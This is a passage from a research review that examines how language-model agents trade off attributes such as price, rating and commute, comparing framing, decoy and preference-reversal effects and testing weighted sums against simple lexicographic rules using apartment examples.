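Many of these cues arguably should change the choice. Someone who calls a knife a treat is telling the assistant something about what they want, and an assistant that ignored it would be worse. Sun and colleagues raise the possibility that the models are inferring the user's preferences from the context, which might explain why the frontier models in their sample were the most sensitive to these cues.

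The reply explains much of their results. The cue that openly mentions a treat had the largest effect, and the gift card cue, which reveals little about the user's taste, had the smallest. One practical cue asks for a replacement "without overpaying" and another describes a page sorted by price, so a model that turns to cheaper products after reading them is following instructions. The researchers nevertheless write that the cues never mention price or quality.

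Seller claims can be informative too. When Buecheler and colleagues attached a recommendation from audio experts to a coffee machine, the premium was only 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for a recommendation from coffee experts. GPT-4o was responding to the relevance of the recommendation, as a sensible shopper would if the claim were true. Even the random suggestions in the basket game contained some information. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes an example in which the suggested basket has eight prizes worth 19 points each. That guarantees 152 points before costs, slightly more than a random pick earns on average.

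Other results don't fit as well. Qwen 3 32B became less sensitive to quality when the user was considering an upgrade, which is no reason for quality to matter less. A gift card might justify spending a little more if the balance is only good in one shop, but it hardly justifies 36% more premium choices when the user keeps what is left. A suggested basket contains the same information whether it arrives early or late, so its timing is no reason to choose differently.

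The reply is weakest for attribute framing, though it has some force even there because a speaker's choice of words can convey information. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* suggests that a thirsty person might prefer to call a glass half empty. Similarly, a model might suspect that a listing mentions returns because there is a problem. But the listing states the return rate, which is the same for both products, so it is hard to defend giving that suspicion a weight equal to 22% of the price.

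A direct test is to tell the model what the user wants and then add the cue. If a tenant says that saving 20 minutes is worth at most €60 a month to them, calling the new apartment a treat shouldn't make the model recommend B at €100 extra. In the ACES experiments, which came close to this test, the "Overall Pick" badge lost its effect once the prompt described a price-sensitive user, as expected if the models had been using the badge to guess what an unknown shopper would like.

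## Testing whether different questions give the same tradeoff

Most of the weights so far have come from asking a model to choose between options. A researcher can also ask what a tenant would pay for apartment B, or what rent would make B exactly as good as A. The form of the question is called the *elicitation method*. If a model has a single exchange rate between rent and time, every method should give the same rate, and adding a third apartment to the list shouldn't change it.

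### People choose one option and price another higher

People often make different tradeoffs depending on how they are asked. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male students choose one bet from each of several pairs and later name a price for each bet separately. One bet in each pair had the better chance of winning and the other had the larger prize. Students who chose the likelier bet often put a higher price on the other one, a pattern now known as a *preference reversal*. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, which gives the prize more weight than when they choose between bets without that starting point.

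The highway safety experiment described earlier, from *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012, a reprint of a 1988 paper), shows a similar effect without gambling. People tend to give the most important attribute more weight when choosing between two options than when *matching* them, which means filling in a missing number to make them equal. For example, a tenant who cares most about rent might say that B at €1,050 would be as good as A, yet choose A when B costs €1,000.

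A difference between methods doesn't always mean preferences have changed. Suppose someone slightly prefers option B, chooses it 80% of the time, and names prices that favor it only 60% of the time. Naming prices may be noisier than choosing. As long as the noise favors neither option, a stable preference requires only that both figures fall on the same side of 50%.

In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 323 earlier experiments on risk and 424 newer ones. In roughly 70% to 80% of them, people favored the safer option more often when choosing than when pricing. But under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the newer ones were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. A more powerful test, which linked each person's choices to their own prices,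 rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 datasets. But choosing made people more cautious in only about half of the datasets, so the reversals had no consistent direction.

A study of models should therefore repeat both kinds of question and count a gap as a reversal only if the answers fall on opposite sides of 50%. Buecheler and colleagues compare human reversals with the mismatch they found between GPT-4o's choice rates and its price premiums, but the resemblance is loose because both of these measures come from choices.

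### One set of values for two kinds of question

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Matthew Ford and colleagues compared two pricing questions. They gave a model a short description of a user and asked for the highest price the user would pay for one item. In a separate conversation, they showed the model two items with listed prices and asked how much one price would have to change to make the two offers equally good.

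Suppose the model estimates that a tenant would pay at most €1,000 for A and €1,150 for B. A rents for €900, which is €100 below the tenant's limit, and B rents for €1,000, which is €150 below it. B's rent could therefore rise by €50 before the two were equally good deals. If the model gives €120 when asked directly how large that rise could be, the two estimates differ by €70.

A related test uses only the second kind of question. Apartment M costs €950 and is 30 minutes away. If raising M's price by €30 would make it only as good as A, and raising B's price by €40 would make it only as good as M, then raising B's price by €70 should make it only as good as A. An answer of €120 instead of €70 would leave a gap of €50.

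Ford and colleagues also looked for the single set of values that best fit all the answers. They let each item take any value, so a poor fit can't be due to a wrong formula for combining commute, size and other attributes.

The study covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three user descriptions for each, such as someone who mainly wants low rent. Six models answered 300 questions 15 times each. In this table, misfit is the typical distance between a model's average answers and the single set of values that fits them best, as a percentage of listed prices. The other columns count the comparisons in which a gap was too large to be chance.

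| Model | Misfit: flights | Misfit: apartments | Misfit: hotels | Highest prices disagree with direct comparison (of 48) | Steps disagree with direct comparison (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 53 |
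| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 6 |

No model's answers fit a single set of values. Five models failed the overall test for all nine combinations of product type and user, and Qwen failed it for four. Qwen's misfit was still larger than GPT-5.5's in all three domains, so failing fewer tests doesn't make it the most consistent model. Its answers to the same question probably varied more, which makes a real gap harder to distinguish from chance.

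Many of the gaps would not change a recommendation. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favored opposite offers in one of 48 comparisons for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and in six for Claude. In those cases, an assistant that asked itself for the highest prices would recommend a different option than one that compared the offers directly.

Splitting a change into smaller steps made the answers less consistent. In an additional test with four changes in flight time or apartment size, GPT-5.5's average gap grew from 5.8% of the price with two steps to 11.6% with 16. For GPT-OSS, it grew from 8.3% to 36.2%. Rounding may explain part of the increase, because an error of a few dollars per step adds up over 16 steps. The exact growth rates are unreliable because the test covered only four changes.

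### When price doesn't simply subtract

These tests assume that a tenant's gain from an apartment is its value minus its rent, and that every euro counts the same. Economists call this *quasi-linear* utility, and a sensible tenant's preferences can violate it.

Suppose A is worth €1,000 to a tenant and B is worth €1,220, but the tenant can't pay more than €1,150. The highest rent they would pay for B is then €1,150. If A is listed at €900 and B at €1,000, B's rent could rise by €120 before the two were equally good. These are the same answers as in the example above, and the €70 gap comes entirely from the budget. If B were listed at €1,100, the budget would even make the tenant's preference appear to reverse. Subtracting each listed rent from the highest rent the tenant would pay would make A look better by €50, while the tenant would actually prefer B by €20.

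An extra euro may also matter more when the rent is already high. Only the direct comparison lists prices, and the model might take a price as a sign of quality. In both cases, the answers could differ even if the model understands what the user wants.

Such explanations seem most plausible for the hotels, where listed prices ran from $100 to $1,000 a night and ratings from 0.5 to 5 stars. The hotel data were also harder to fit, with only three values to adjust for 23 questions, compared with about 20 values for just under 40 questions in the other domains. But the fit isn't the only problem, because large gaps also appeared when Ford and colleagues compared the two kinds of question directly. The gap was clearly at least a quarter of the listed price in two to nine of the 12 hotel comparisons, depending on the model. For flights and for apartments, no model had more than two such gaps in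 18 comparisons.

Budgets explain the flight results less well. The starting fares were $220, $360 and $520, and no user mentioned a spending limit. GPT-5.5 still gave conflicting answers in all 18 flight comparisons, and Claude's answers favored opposite flights in five, so at least some of the inconsistency is probably real.

Giving the model a plain choice could show which answer better predicts what it does. In the apartment example, a researcher would ask it to choose between A at €900 and B at €1,085. The highest rents imply that the model should choose A, and the direct comparison implies B. Ford and colleagues didn't include such choices. They also didn't ask people the same questions, so their study can't show which answers users would agree with or whether people would be more consistent.

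### What a third apartment should and shouldn't change

The list of options can matter as much as the form of the question. The logit model assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that the relative preference between A and B shouldn't depend on which other options are available.

Suppose apartment C costs €1,050 and is 25 minutes away. It is worse than B on both attributes but has a shorter commute than A. With the earlier weights of 0.02 per euro and 0.12 per minute, adding C would lower B's share from 60% to 53% and A's from 40% to 36%. B would still be chosen 1.5 times as often as A.

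Adding an option like C often makes people more likely to choose B, which is called the *decoy effect* or attraction effect. If B's share rose above 60%, fixed scores with random noise could not explain the increase, because under that model a new option can only take choices away from the others.

If apartment D, which costs €1,150 and is 5 minutes away, replaces C, B becomes the middle option instead of the expensive one. The *compromise effect* is the tendency for people to choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an experiment in which people chose a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one equally often. Other people could also choose a third camera that was better and more expensive still. Among them, the middle camera kept about half of the choices and the other two shared the rest, so the middle camera was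 clearly more popular than the cheap one.

A chooser can show the decoy effect without the compromise effect. For example, someone might rank the apartments on each attribute and choose the one with the lowest total. When C joins the list, A falls from second to third on commute, while B stays first on commute and second on rent, so B gains on A. When D joins instead, B is second on both attributes, while A and D are each first on one and third on the other. All three have the same total, so B gets no advantage from being in the middle. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves a similar result for a more general rule of this kind. A model that passes a compromise test could therefore still be vulnerable to decoys.

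Some violations of the principle are sensible. If a second apartment in B's building has the same rent and commute, people who like B will split between the two, so B's share may halve while A's stays the same.

Adding a third option also changes where the first two appear in the list, so a researcher should use all six orders. Controlling for order becomes more important with longer lists. Lin and colleagues found that models still favored early options when the numbering ran backwards, so they were responding to position, not to low numbers.

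Even in people, the effect of a decoy can be small outside the laboratory. Devine et al. (2025) found a decoy effect in 3.6 million wine purchases from British grocery stores, but it changed preferences by only about 1%.

### Decoys and added options in models

The evidence on general language models is mixed. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found both decoy and compromise effects in several GPT models, although the detailed patterns differed from those in people. It also found that adding a worse option can make a model less likely to choose the similar, better one, which is the opposite of a decoy effect. Which effect appears may therefore depend on how the worse option compares with the others.

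*Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models. The direction of the effect differed between models, but the design makes this hard to interpret. In the phone questions, the decoy was meant to be a worse version of phone A, which cost $800 or $900. However, some decoys cost only $600, and some had a larger battery than phone A. If the researchers used every combination of prices and batteries, the decoy was worse than or equal to phone A on every attribute in only three of the eight combinations. Choosing a phone because it is $300 cheaper does not indicate bias. This study and the one by Xie and colleagues are both from 2025 and are weak evidence about current models.

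The most careful recent test of irrelevant alternatives examined the decision model Jev. Rajput and colleagues fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before collecting almost 300,000 answers. For each text, such as a bank message, they measured the odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added another label.

Besides the shifts from off-topic labels described earlier, they found that adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which moved the odds toward the correct label by about 10%. A decoy effect would have moved the odds the other way. However, a similar label isn't necessarily a worse version of the original, so this isn't the same as adding apartment C.

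They also added a paraphrase of the wrong label. If Jev had treated it as an unrelated option as appealing as the original, the correct label's probability would have fallen from 66% to about 49%. It fell only to 64%, so Jev mostly treated the two wrong labels as the same option. The paraphrase received about a third of the wrong labels' combined probability instead of half, so the exact wording still mattered.

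Jev was more stable than Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small general model that the researchers tested for comparison. Adding one label to Qwen's prompt typically changed the odds by a factor of two to three.

Asking a separate yes/no question about each label almost eliminated the problem, but Jev then chose the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. With 128 labels, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 85% when it chose from the list. A shopping agent that scored each apartment separately might also make worse choices, because it couldn't compare them. The tasks in this study had correct answers and no attributes to trade off, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for apartments.

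### Random noise or several orderings?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the common assumption that inconsistent answers are noise around one underlying order of preference. Seven models with publicly available weights compared every pair in four sets of 50 items. They judged which joke was funnier, which person should be sacrificed in a traffic dilemma, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers repeated each comparison with four wordings, with the items in both orders and with random labels.

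Suppose a model picks X over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time. If each option has one score and the same kind of independent noise affects every score, the model must pick X over Z at least 70% of the time. The researchers measured how far the models' actual choice rates fell below this minimum and compared the gap with what chance could produce. In nearly every case, a single ranking with noise could not explain the answers, and the inconsistency remained when the wording and the order of the options were held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

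Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several orderings, each consistent in itself. Three apartments show how this could produce a circle:

| Apartment | Rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €900 | 40 min | 50 m² |
| Y | €950 | 20 min | 40 m² |
| Z | €1,000 | 30 min | 60 m² |

If a model decides by rent in a third of its answers, by commute in another third and by size in the rest, it picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two times out of three. A single set of weights fitted to these answers would describe none of them well, and a user who asks once gets an answer based on only one attribute.

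The researchers fitted up to five orderings to each model's answers, then used them to predict its answers on pairs they had left out. In most cases, several orderings predicted these answers at least as well as one did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities. The estimated number of orderings ranged from one to almost five, although the method recovered five orderings less reliably than four.

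A model that uses several orderings does not necessarily have several sets of values. Four of the seven models seemed to use at least two orderings for city populations, even though these have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seemed confused about Denver. It ranked the city third in two orderings, which together accounted for 41% of its answers, and 41st in its most common ordering.

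The explanation is also incomplete, because Gemma 4 31B was significantly inconsistent on all four tasks, but the best fit used only one ordering for three of them. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like several orderings. Differences in how hard the comparisons are could have the same effect, since two similar apartments are easier to compare than two that differ in every respect.

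A model that always takes the apartment that is better on two of the three attributes would also produce the circle, choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X every time. A model that switches between orderings would give each of these answers only about two times out of three, so repeating the questions would distinguish the two explanations.

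## Telling a weighted sum from a simple rule

A model that always picks the apartment that is better on two of three attributes is counting attributes, not computing a weighted sum. You can't tell this from a good logit fit, but the difference matters to a tenant. An assistant that uses a weighted sum will accept €5 more in rent for a much shorter commute, while one that goes strictly by rent never will, even though the two may agree on most apartments.

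### Six rules and one pair of apartments

Suppose apartment E costs €940 a month, is 35 minutes from work and measures 50 m², while F costs €960, is 20 minutes away and measures 60 m².

The *weighted additive rule* is the weighted sum from the earlier sections. With weights of 0.02 per euro, 0.12 per minute and 0.05 per square meter, F loses 0.4 on rent but gains 1.8 on commute and 0.5 on size, so it wins by 1.9.

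*Tallying* counts the attributes on which each apartment is better and ignores the size of the differences. F wins two to one, and it would still win if it cost €600 more.

*Take-the-best* is a lexicographic rule. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) describes a chooser who works down a ranked list of attributes and stops at the first one that separates the two options. If rent is first on the list, the chooser picks E because it is €20 cheaper and never considers the commute.

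The *lexicographic semiorder* also works down a list, but it skips differences too small to notice. If the minimum difference is €50 for rent and 5 minutes for commuting, the €20 difference in rent doesn't count, and F is chosen for its shorter commute.

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed *elimination by aspects* in 1972. The chooser picks an attribute at random, with important ones more likely to come up, drops every apartment that falls short on it, and repeats this until one apartment is left. Someone who wants to pay at most €950 and commute at most 30 minutes keeps E if rent comes up first and F if the commute does, so the same chooser can give different answers to the same question.

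With *fixed cutoffs*, the chooser applies the same limits every time. A renter with limits of €1,000 and 30 minutes takes F. If several apartments pass, the chooser needs another rule to choose among them, such as taking the cheapest or, like Simon's homeowner, the first.

The weighted additive rule and tallying are compensatory, because both let F's shorter commute help make up for its higher rent. The other four rules are noncompensatory. *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (2026) cites many studies in which people rejected an option because of one poor attribute, despite its advantages on others. It proposes a rule in between, under which gains can make up for losses only up to a limit.

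Five of the six rules can lead to F, so a model's choice of F rules out only take-the-best with rent at the top. We would also learn little from a choice of E, since a weighted sum with a heavier weight on rent would lead to E too.

### Building a pair on which the rules disagree

Suppose apartments differ only in whether they are near the office, have a balcony and come with furniture, and the weights on these yes-or-no attributes are 4, 2 and 1. An apartment near the office always scores higher than one that isn't, because 4 is more than 2 plus 1. If both or neither are near the office, one with a balcony scores higher than one without, because 2 is more than 1. The weighted sum therefore gives the same answer as a lexicographic rule for every possible pair, and no number of choices between such apartments can show which one a model is using. Weights like these, where each is larger than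 the sum of all the smaller ones, are called *noncompensatory weights*.

With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the weighted sum and the lexicographic rule rarely disagree. The three features make eight possible apartments and 28 pairs. In 19 pairs, one apartment dominates the other, so all sensible rules agree. In eight of the other nine, the weighted sum either agrees with the lexicographic rule or produces a tie. The rules disagree only in the remaining pair, which sets the most important feature against both of the others. A researcher who draws pairs at random would therefore see that pair about once in 28 choices.

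In that critical pair, apartment G is near the office but has no balcony or furniture, while H is far away and has both.

| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights 4, 2, 1 | G | 4 against 3 |
| Weighted sum, weights 3, 2, 2 | H | 3 against 4 |
| Tallying | H | One advantage against two |
| Take-the-best, office first | G | G is nearer |
| Lexicographic semiorder, office first | G | A yes-or-no difference is always noticeable |
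| Elimination by aspects, odds of 4, 2, 1 | G 57% of the time | The office comes up first in 4 of 7 cases |
| Fixed cutoff: must be near the office | G | H fails |

The researcher first has to find out which feature the model ranks highest, using pairs that differ in only two features. If the model chooses the office over the balcony alone and over the furniture alone, but chooses the balcony and furniture together over the office, the smaller advantages have added up, which no lexicographic rule allows. If it still chooses the office over both together, it isn't tallying, but it could be using a weighted sum with noncompensatory weights.

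A weighted sum can also give the same choices as a simple rule, depending on its weights. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents designed experiments on which two theories of human choice disagreed, ran them on people and rewrote the theory that did worse. One of the resulting theories raises every weight to a power that differs from person to person. Raising 3, 2 and 2 to the power of 0 gives three equal weights, which is tallying. A power of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a power of 2 gives 9, 4 and 4, so the office outweighs the other two features together. On this theory, a person who seems to follow a simple rule is adding up weights that are either about equal or very unequal.

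### Further ways to separate the rules

When the weights are noncompensatory, yes-or-no attributes can't distinguish a weighted sum from a simple rule, but attributes with many levels can. If a model always takes the nearer apartment, the researcher can keep lowering the rent on the other one, from €900 to €500 and then to €100. A model that decides by commute alone will never switch, so a single reliable switch rules out that rule. If the model doesn't switch, it may still be using a weighted sum with a very large weight on commuting, and the range of rents shows how large that weight would have to be.

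Buecheler and colleagues did something similar when they raised the price of a product with an added sales sentence. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose that product, as it would under a simple rule, but it switched when the price rose enough. The price gap at which it switched differed by up to a factor of 13 between sentences, so GPT-4o was trading the sentence against the price. A semiorder that checks price first could also produce a switch, since it would choose by the sentence until the price gap became noticeable, but the switch would come at the same gap for every sentence.

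A researcher can detect a semiorder by the circular preferences it produces. For example, suppose a chooser ignores rent differences under €50 and compares apartments at €900, €940 and €980 with commutes of 40, 30 and 20 minutes. The chooser prefers the €940 apartment to the €900 one and the €980 apartment to the €940 one, because the commutes are shorter, but prefers the €900 apartment to the €980 one, because the €80 difference is above the threshold. A weighted sum can't reliably produce all three choices. A researcher who compares only apartments with neighboring prices will miss the circle.

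Overall fit is less informative, because the wrong rule can still match most choices. In *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) simulated semiorder choosers, who decide by the most important attribute on which the options differ noticeably. Attributes varied at random between 0 and 1, and the smallest noticeable difference was 0.2. Two random values differ by more than that in 64% of pairs. With four attributes, the most important one therefore decides 64% of the choices, the next one 23%, and the last two together 11%, while just under 2% are guesses. A weighted sum with a heavy weight on the top attribute would match most of these choices, even though the choosers don't use a weighted sum. Across the five rules that Cao and colleagues simulated, methods that assume less about the formula generally predicted choices better than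 a standard logit.

A weighted sum has more numbers to adjust than a simple rule, so it is fairer to compare the two on new choices than on the choices used to fit the weights. In Freedman and Toni's experiments, fitted weights predicted 80% of the models' new choices, equal weights predicted 69% and a count of advantages predicted 63%, though the comparison didn't include a lexicographic rule.

Such comparisons have found that the simplest rules predict people's choices poorly. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) tested several theories on ten experiments in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. Take-the-best's predictions of the share of people choosing an option were typically off by about 33 percentage points, and tallying's by about 40. A mixed rule, which decides on one attribute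 if the options differ enough on it and otherwise adds up all the attributes, was off by about 14 points. The agents had found this rule using only simulated choices, so they could not have tailored it to these ten experiments.

Researchers can also record which information a chooser looks at, a method called *process tracing*. A weighted sum requires every number, whereas take-the-best requires one attribute for each option, and more only to break a tie. The mouse experiment by Payne and colleagues used this method on students, and the basket game by Cherep and colleagues used it on models. The method doesn't work when a prompt lists all the attributes, because the model receives them all at once. Even when the numbers are hidden, a model may reveal one and then give it no weight, so the method is better at ruling attributes out than at showing that they affected the choice.

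### What the web-shop experiments measured

The best-known claim that shopping agents follow simple rules comes from experiments by Cherep and colleagues in their simulated web shop. Their software, ABxLab, changes a web page before the agent sees it. They told the agent to add the better of the two products to the cart.

The researchers used 50 pairs of products whose ratings were at most 10 points apart on a 100-point scale and whose prices were at most 50% apart. They added one of ten sentences to one product's page or to neither, for example that the product was a best seller or was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. That made 1,500 trials per model. They then repeated the experiment with 50 new pairs whose ratings were equal, and again with the same new pairs after editing the prices to be equal too. Including some smaller experiments, they ran more than 80,000 trials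 across the 17 models.

The table shows results for eight models and for 30 people, who each made 50 choices between the original pairs. The figures are differences in percentage points. An effect of 60 for a lower price means roughly that the cheaper product was chosen 80% of the time and the other 20%.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Added sentence | Added sentence, equal ratings and prices |
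|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81 | 12 | 56 | 9 | 39 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 83 | 8 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 | 31 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66 | 6 | −6 | 24 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 5 | 9 | – | 10 | – |

For people, only the added sentence had a statistically significant effect. The average effect of ratings, price, viewing order and added sentences was about 7 points for people, 13 for the least sensitive model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 31 for the most sensitive (Claude Sonnet 4). In most models, viewing order had a larger effect when the ratings were equal, usually favoring the product the agent viewed second. GPT-4.1 Nano showed near-zero effects because it usually chose the first product.

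When the researchers made the prices equal, the product that had been cheaper no longer had an advantage. The agents had been responding to the listed price, not to some other feature of cheap products.

### Ratings first, then price?

Cherep and colleagues interpret these results as a hierarchy in which the agents go by ratings if they can, then by price, then by the added sentence. As evidence, they point out that price mattered much more once the ratings were equal. The effect of a lower price grew in 15 of the 17 models, for example from 30 points to 93 in Llama 4 Maverick.

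A weighted sum predicts the same thing. Suppose a logit model adds 3 to a product's score for a better rating and 1.5 for a lower price, and the cheaper product has the better rating in half of the original pairs.

| Cheaper product's rating | Its lead in score | Its share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 4.5 | 99% |
| Worse | −1.5 | 18% |
| Equal | 1.5 | 82% |

When the ratings differ, the cheaper product wins just under 59% of the time on average, a price effect of 17 points. When the ratings are equal, the price effect is 64 points, although neither weight has changed. The effect of a better rating is 81 points. These figures are close to o4 Mini's 12, 56 and 81. Ratings decided most of the original choices by such a large margin that price could rarely change the outcome.

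Changing the products may also have contributed. The researchers made the original pairs by sorting each category by price and pairing neighbors. Products with equal ratings are harder to find, so the two products in a new pair could be up to ten places apart on the list. The new price gaps were probably larger, and a larger gap should have a larger effect under a weighted sum.

If an agent follows a strict hierarchy and chooses by rating whenever ratings differ, price should affect its choices only when ratings are tied. The original pairs don't fit this well, since 13 of the 17 models significantly favored the cheaper product. Some of those pairs may have had equal ratings, however, so the test isn't conclusive. Analyzing the pairs with different ratings separately from the ties would make it much stronger.

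The behavior closest to a ratings-first rule appeared in a smaller experiment with 20 sets of three products and six models. Having the highest rating was worth 98 points for o3 and 91 for GPT-5, but being the cheapest was still worth 42 and 54 points, respectively. Under a strict ratings-first rule, price would matter only when the top ratings tie.

Choices that become nearly certain when everything else is equal don't show that a model is using a simple rule either. Models may have switched to a simpler rule in the ACES dominance tests, but a weighted sum without noise would also pick the cheaper of two otherwise identical products every time, however small the price difference, because no other attribute would offset it.

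### When a bigger difference doesn't matter more

The evidence on the size of differences is better. If a model uses a weighted sum, it should choose a product more often when it is 50% cheaper than when it is 5% cheaper, as long as other differences sometimes favor the more expensive product. Take-the-best and tallying use only the direction of each difference, so how much cheaper the product is should not matter.

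Cherep and colleagues tested this with new pairs that covered a wide range of price gaps at similar ratings and of rating gaps at similar prices. Being cheaper helped, but beyond a certain point, further price cuts had little effect. Even a 100% price difference had only a modest influence on the choice. An extra rating point rarely affected the choice, except with Claude Sonnet 4. They conclude that the direction of a difference seems to affect agents' choices more than its size.

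This is hard to reconcile with a fixed weight per dollar, but it can be explained without a simple rule. The researchers sampled these pairs from the catalog, and a camera at half the price of another is probably worse. A large price gap then comes with a large quality gap, and their effects partly cancel. Changing the price of the same camera step by step would avoid this problem. The rating result may have a simpler explanation. The shop shows ratings as percentages, and if the one-point difference was a percentage point, we should expect a weak effect.

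Sensitivity to price may also fall gradually as the difference grows. A €50 difference can matter without a €100 difference mattering twice as much, and the effects of price and other attributes can still add up. Jagadish and colleagues found this pattern in people's choices, where equal steps in an expert's rating had less effect at higher ratings, and confirmed it in a preregistered study with new participants.

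More importantly, price and rating didn't conflict in these pairs, because the experiment kept one nearly constant while it varied the other. It therefore couldn't show whether a large enough discount would overcome a worse rating. A researcher could test this by pairing a better-rated product with a cheaper one, then cutting the cheaper one's price until the agent switches. If GPT-5 still chose the better-rated product at ten times the other's price, that would strongly support the hierarchy.

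The added sentence "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" allows a rough check on whether agents consider how much an advantage is worth, because it is a good deal on cookies but most people have little use for a second video projector. The offer increased how often agents chose the cookies by 61 points and the projector by 51. Averaged over categories in the original pairs, the effect was 42 points for consumable goods and 37 for durable ones. The agents responded slightly more where the offer was more useful, but most of the effect didn't depend on that. A free projector has some resale value, so the large effect isn't entirely unreasonable.

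The agents' behavior before the choice doesn't show whether they used a weighted sum or a simple rule. Some chose quickly and others went back to pages they had already seen, but rating and price appeared on the same page, so page visits don't show which one an agent used. The instructions also told the agents to visit every tab and write down all the information they would need, so an agent that followed them would look thorough whatever rule it used. When GPT-4o searched the agents' written reasoning for the deciding factors, the full hierarchy was hard to see, although the attributes the agents mentioned matched the measured effects fairly well.

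### User profiles as switches

Cherep and colleagues tested six of the models with the one-line user profiles mentioned earlier, such as "on a tight budget". Each profile raised or lowered the importance of ratings, price, expert recommendations, or ratings and price together.

When the user highly valued expert recommendations, the models almost always chose the product with the added sentence, and price and ratings mostly stopped mattering. When the user distrusted experts, the sentence's effect nearly disappeared and occasionally reversed. The profiles about price and ratings worked similarly. The researchers compare the profiles to switches, and on the project's website they say the users' preferences acted "almost like hard rules."

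A large change in a weight could look like a switch to a simple rule. If "tight budget" makes the price weight several times as large, the model will choose the cheaper product nearly every time when the ratings are only a few points apart. The ACES results for price-sensitive users suggest this kind of change in weight, because a better rating could still make up for a small price increase. A real switch is more likely for the budget student in the hotel study, where one model followed price so strictly that the fit failed.

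A weighted sum and a simple rule predict different choices when a small saving requires a large sacrifice. A researcher could tell the model that a tenant is on a tight budget and offer one apartment at €900 with a 60-minute commute and another at €901 with a 10-minute commute. A model that only minimizes rent would choose the €900 apartment, while a model using almost any weighted sum would choose the other.

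If a model picked the €900 apartment, it might only be treating the profile as an instruction. If the profile also said that the tenant would pay a little more for a much shorter commute, the model's choice would show whether it can trade rent against commute time when the user asks it to.

### Direct tests of noncompensatory rules

Few studies have directly tested whether language models use noncompensatory rules, and none discussed here does so by increasing a losing attribute's advantage across a range of priced products. The closest is *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026). It gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B a person's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer.

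Suppose a tenant ranks a balcony first, then parking, a lift and a storage room. One apartment has the balcony and the storage room, and another has the parking and the lift. The tenant values the balcony more than either feature of the second apartment, but values both of those more than the storage room. The ranking doesn't show how large these differences are, so the correct answer is that we can't tell which apartment the tenant would prefer.

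All four models almost always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. A weighted sum could explain that choice only if the top item were worth more than the other 20 together. In most answers, the models applied the top-item rule without labeling it an assumption. Hosseini and colleagues also found the pattern with several kinds of rankings.

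This is good evidence that these models use a lexicographic rule when all they have is a ranking. It is weaker evidence about shopping, because the items had no prices or sizes for the models to weigh. The models were also inferring someone else's preferences rather than choosing by default. But users often describe what they want as a ranking. A tenant who tells an assistant that rent matters most and the commute comes second may get the cheapest apartment, even if another costs €5 more and saves half an hour.

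There is also some evidence of fixed cutoffs, most clearly so far from Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted about €1 for a wait of any length up to five hours in the waiting experiments described earlier. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 versions of shopping agents on 291 tasks of filling a basket within a budget. 85% of the baskets met the budget when the user gave an upper limit, and 87% did when the user gave a range. When the user asked to spend "around" some amount, only 49% came close enough, often because the agent spent too little. *ComboShoppingBench* attributes this to agents treating the amount as a limit, but a general preference for cheap products would have the same effect. If the amount works as a cutoff, many totals should lie just below it and few just above, whereas a preference for low prices should leave many totals far below.

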